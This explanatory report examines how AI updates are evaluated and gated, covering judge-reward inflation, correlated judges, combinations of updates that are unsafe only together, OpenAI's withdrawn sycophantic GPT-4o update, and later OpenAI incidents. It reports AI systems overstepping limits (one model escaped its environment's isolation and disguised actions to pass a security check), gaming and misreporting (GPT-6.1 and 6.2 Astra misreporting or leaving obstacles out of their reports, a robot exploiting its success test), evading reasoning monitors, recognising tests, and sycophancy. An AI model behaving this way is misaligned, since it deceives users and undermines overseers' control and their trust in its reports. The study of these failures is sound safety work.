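Realistic deployment tests are expensive, so Wang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing which candidates to test. The company uses earlier updates with both proxy and real scores to estimate how far proxy improvements tend to differ from real ones, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then corrects the new candidates' proxy scores, calculates how much testing each candidate is expected to improve the final choice per unit of cost, tests the one with the highest value, and updates its estimates. It repeats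 this until the budget runs out, then picks the option with the highest expected gain, which may be to make no update.

Consider three hypothetical candidates:

| Candidate | Expected gain after correction | Standard deviation | Expected benefit of an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| C | −0.50 | 0.15 | almost 0 |

B and C are equally uncertain, but hardly any plausible result would make C the best choice. B could easily turn out better than A, so the rule tests B first.

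The measure of success was *regret*, the real gain of the best option minus that of the chosen one. In Leduc, with two tests per decision, the rule cut average regret from 0.046 under random allocation to 0.009. In Kuhn it made almost no difference (0.056 against 0.058), and in the stag hunt the result was too uncertain to show whether the rule helped. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four tests, regret fell from 0.0435 to 0.0055. An earlier driving experiment was less favourable, and with a single test the rule did worse than random allocation.

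All of these deployment tests were simulations. The rule also assumes that the correction learned from past updates applies to new ones, and that a test measures the true objective precisely enough to settle the choice.

### A judge that approves more while accuracy stands still

The drift example used hand-designed harmful updates, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that ordinary training can produce something similar. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also compared final answers with the correct ones, but did not show the model this comparison or use it in training.

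After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94. True accuracy was 0.21 before and 0.20 after, averaged over three runs. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate in this way and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the problem rather than the training method.

The accuracy was low because Zhou had told the model to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Low accuracy made a large gap possible, because the judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the gap could reach 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. When the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 points. In a repetition with a Gemma model, the pass rate was inflated in three of five runs, so this failure isn't inevitable even when accuracy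 is low enough to allow it.

The usual correction for a single imperfect judge would not have helped if the company had calibrated that correction on the baseline. The judge accepted 65% of the baseline's wrong answers, and a correction based on that rate would put the trained model's accuracy at about 92%.

### Why judges with shared errors don't check one another

A panel of judges catches more of these errors than a single judge only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 1 in 1,000 wrong answers. But if they all accept the same 10%, those with a tidy calculation, the panel also accepts 10%. Training an agent to satisfy any of the judges then makes wrong answers with tidy calculations more common, and the share of wrong answers that the panel accepts rises towards 100%.

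Zhou had other models score the same answers, with these results in the run where the effect was smallest:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Training used only the first judge, but the other judges also accepted the new errors. After training, the unanimous panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if the judges' errors had been independent, so most of its weakness came from the rise in each judge's own error rate. When Zhou used the whole panel as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

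Zhou proves a general version, assuming that each judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible. Any voting rule in which an extra approval never hurts a candidate then has the same weakness, whether it requires one approval, a majority or unanimity.

Asking one judge many times is no safer than asking it once. If each check errs at most a third of the time and the checks are independent, the majority of N checks errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 checks. But Lu (2026) points out in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that this bound doesn't apply to correlated calls to a judge. If the judge reliably accepts a certain wrong answer, the majority of 101 calls will accept it too.

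Shared errors also distort a later audit. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, write b for the bias of the judge used in development and λ for the share of that bias that the auditor has too. If the auditor's remaining errors average to zero, then

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ · (expected rise in b).

The audit is right on average when λ = 0, and the auditor adds nothing to the original judge when λ = 1. Applying this formula to Zhou's figures gives a λ of roughly 0.6 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama. Accuracy had not risen, yet an audit by Gemma would have reported a gain of about 12 points and one by Llama about 5, so a judge from another company is not necessarily independent.

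### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of these problems itself, yet it approved wrong answers when shown them. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution. That rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could still see the candidate's answer.

If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of wrong acceptances can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When used as the training reward, a judge that never saw the candidate's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This removed the false progress, but true accuracy stayed flat.

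The method needs a judge that can do the task itself, and it needs answers that a program can match exactly. On programming problems, committing to an answer first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The method doesn't yet suit the assistant's medical advice or other free text, where two correct replies may have few words in common. It also needs a judge that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the policy.

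### Two safe updates that are unsafe together

Even a perfect evaluation of each update on its own can miss harm that arises only when updates are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep revising their memory, prompts, skills and tools while the language model stays fixed. In its example, a rule lets members of an authorised group use the listed bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account called BoA to the list. Bob gains access to BoA only if both updates are made.

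To find real cases, they ran each task with the original agent, with either update alone, and with both. They kept only pairs for which the first three versions were safe and still useful, and counted how often the fourth was unsafe:

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

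That makes 43 failures, none involving an attacker. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though each update and each pair in the set was safe. The shares are weak evidence of how common such failures are in practice, because they depend heavily on how each benchmark combines tasks and updates.

A gate that tests each update separately against the original agent would accept two updates that are safe alone but unsafe together. Testing the second update with the first installed is better, but it reveals the failure only if a test task uses both changes. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three components, and one more version of any component adds 120.

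Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the running agent and check a combination of updates just before an action uses it. Their monitor checked between 20% and 34% of the actions and left a failure rate of at most 1.27%. It can miss a combination because a language model helps decide which ones to watch. If the company detects the failures in this study in time, rollback is simple, because undoing either update in a pair restores a version that passed.

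### What the remedies have to assume

A hidden audit, like Zhou's comparison with the correct answers, works only if nobody uses its results to choose updates, settings or a stopping point, and if its grader doesn't share the development judge's errors. Neither condition is standard practice. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and recorded 60% as including an evaluation on tasks that weren't used for any selection. A language model did most of this coding. People also coded a sample that included 22 of these studies, and among those 22 the figure was 45%. Only ten of the 90 studies reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers would need to spot the pattern Zhou found.

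The audit must also measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics system that accepted changes only after testing them in repeated trials and on a held-out task, but never completed its target task in 123 rounds. Its test counted an object as reached once the robot was inside a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface.

Fixed reference checks are meant for systems that revise their own judge as well as themselves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, one of the systems in the census, compares each replacement judge with fixed objective or human labels, because a rising score might otherwise only mean that the judge has become more lenient. The labels must remain informative about later versions' outputs, so the company needs new labels for outputs that appear after optimisation. The check also covers only the judge. When Chen and colleagues excluded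 the system's own grader from the panel's results, its proof-writing program scored about the same as the human-designed baseline (4.03 against 4.08) instead of beating it.

The third remedy is an explicit allowance for the proxy gap, like the one described in the opening section, which Zhu and colleagues subtract from a predicted gain. Lu combines fresh paired evaluations with an allowance for the mismatch between evaluation and deployment. This allowance needs independent justification, so a company can't derive it from the same judge scores it used to select the update.

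In the six-task example there is no sampling error, each update raises the benchmark by one task, and the gap falls by two. The gate would have rejected all three updates with an allowance of two tasks and accepted all three with an allowance of half a task. Someone could have justified the two-task allowance only by discovering that the original version was solving tasks after the clock had stopped.

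## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

A gate can also miss a decline this way in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, after mostly good test results. None of the tests measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days of its release.

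The main evidence is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). It describes the company's release process in unusual detail, but it is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. It includes no test scores, sample sizes, or comparison with a version trained without the suspected causes of the sycophancy.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour.

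The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 5 points higher than a flattering one. Adding the thumbs reward raises the flattering reply's relative score by 3 points, and a second change raises it by another 3. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 2 points. With both, the flattering reply leads by 1 point, so training pushes the model towards it.

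The GPT-4o update failed in a similar way to the agent updates that were each safe alone but unsafe when combined. OpenAI did test the combined model, but did not test it for sycophancy.

Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the company trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the update over-optimised it. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. This is the case with thumbs feedback in a chat, where users rate replies to their own questions, and often replies about themselves.

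### Which checks could stop the launch

OpenAI lists several kinds of check. They had different powers over the release:

| Check | What it covered | Role | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block | No failure reported |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress | Not reported |
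| Other offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Informed the decision | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels in use | Informed the decision | Slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Informed the decision | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test gave less independent evidence than it seemed to. One of its metrics was thumbs feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the training reward, so a good score there partly confirmed that the training had worked. The side-by-side preferences also depended on what users liked.

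Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed it in GPT-4o "for a while". The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not built that work into its release process. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

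OpenAI then had to choose between favourable measurements and a vague unease. It launched because users who had tried the model liked it, and now says this was the wrong decision. Lambert estimates that the release involved hundreds of signals, and argues that researchers naturally trust measurements over intuition.

The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and experts feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Blocking every update that makes them uneasy would stop more than three good updates for each bad one. Delaying the launch until somebody had written a test for what made the experts uneasy would have been less drastic.

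Lambert also asks whether the new version might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and worse only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI's account doesn't break the results down by type of use, so we can't tell from it whether this was the case. If it was, a release gate that scored personal advice separately might have caught the problem, but only if the score measured something other than user approval.

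### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly without replacing the model. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

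Netflix's canary test detected slower playback in about a minute because the software monitored a metric that captured the delay. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, despite having far more feedback than a canary test would collect. OpenAI cites user feedback and internal signals but doesn't say which was decisive. Lambert describes a large public backlash. The thumbs ratings probably didn't prompt the rollback on their own, since the A/B test had looked favourable.

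OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and would give expert testing more weight. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to describe the known limitations of small updates in future.

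### Why users approved of it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total to test whether people prefer sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges thought the person asking for advice was in the wrong. Participants then read a randomly assigned answer that either took that person's side or agreed with the human judges, and answered questions from that person's point of view. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

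The table shows how the average ratings from the sycophantic groups compared with those from the other groups:

| Rating | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason for the effect on repair is that this model's answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

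These results show how a sound test can approve the wrong model. In the second experiment, the estimated gain in quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.66. A non-inferiority test based on quality would have accepted the sycophantic model even with a margin of zero. Willingness to repair the conflict fell by 0.49 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.75, so a test based on this measure with the same margin would have rejected the model.

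Willingness to repair is also a proxy, because the experiments measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, not what they did later. Some participants in the second experiment may have had nothing to apologise for, since nobody could check whether they were in the wrong. The experiments also used models other than the withdrawn GPT-4o update, so they support OpenAI's explanation without confirming it.

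The findings raise a doubt about one of OpenAI's first remedies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if users tire of flattery or come to regret the advice. But if flattery makes people trust a model and return to it, as Cheng and colleagues found after a single conversation, giving weight to long-term satisfaction could reward flattery too.

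### What the rollback could not restore

The rollback returned users to the earlier GPT-4o, along with any faults that version had. It removed the sycophancy the update had added, but there is little reason to think it removed all sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues built their hypothetical conflicts from cases where GPT-4o sided with a user whom people had judged to be in the wrong. They also tested 11 models on 2,000 cases from an online forum where people had judged the user to be in the wrong, and on average the models told the user they were not at fault in 51% of them.

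The rollback also couldn't undo anything people had done on the model's advice, such as ending a friendship. OpenAI itself said the update could fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company has not published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

Training on feedback collected during the rollout could bring back some of the withdrawn behaviour, because a thumbs-up for a flattering reply looks like any other thumbs-up. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed this feedback from its training data. It does say that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, and restoring the old model would not by itself delete any memories saved during the rollout.

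Users can also become attached to a version. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after users objected. Their reaction suggests that OpenAI would have found the April update harder to withdraw after several months than after a few days. It doesn't show that people missed the flattery, because the version OpenAI brought back was not the one it withdrew in April.

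### An internal model that OpenAI paused and restored

A company can limit such damage by letting very few people use a new model at first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff were using it within the company, with monitoring and limited access, when they noticed failures that the existing tests had missed.

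Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but the benchmark it was working on asked for public submissions, and the model got past its environment's isolation to make one. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions to get past a security check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so controls that approved single actions were not enough.

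OpenAI paused access because of these incidents. It built new tests from them, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

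The pause was based on behaviour that staff had seen, but the evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay and acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same action twice. The replayed situations also came from the deployment whose failures had shaped the safeguards, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

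Even this limited deployment had an effect that OpenAI couldn't reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The method was a useful training technique, but pausing the model would have come just as late if the submission had exposed private data or a security flaw.

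### A release stopped by tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

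The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. These reports rely largely on a Wall Street Journal article and give no scores or thresholds, so it is unclear whether OpenAI applied a fixed standard, a comparison with the baseline, or both.

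Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult. A metric that rewarded finished tasks might have scored the model higher for this improvement, much as the GPT-4o update had done well on thumbs ratings. This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that got worse, and it based its decision on the results. By September, it also required its most capable models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them internally.

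Because GPT-6.1 Astra's measurements were bad, the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its harder promise from 2025, which was to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good.

Shelving the model was a fallback that left users with GPT-6 Astra, so there was nothing to roll back. That baseline had problems too. Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after an incident caused by a different research model. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October.

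On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI's accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than the baseline, GPT-6 Astra, on at least one measure of honest reporting.

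In the same passages, the model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores may indicate a decline. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will be too high, and a candidate that recognises tests more often than the baseline can score the same while behaving worse in use.
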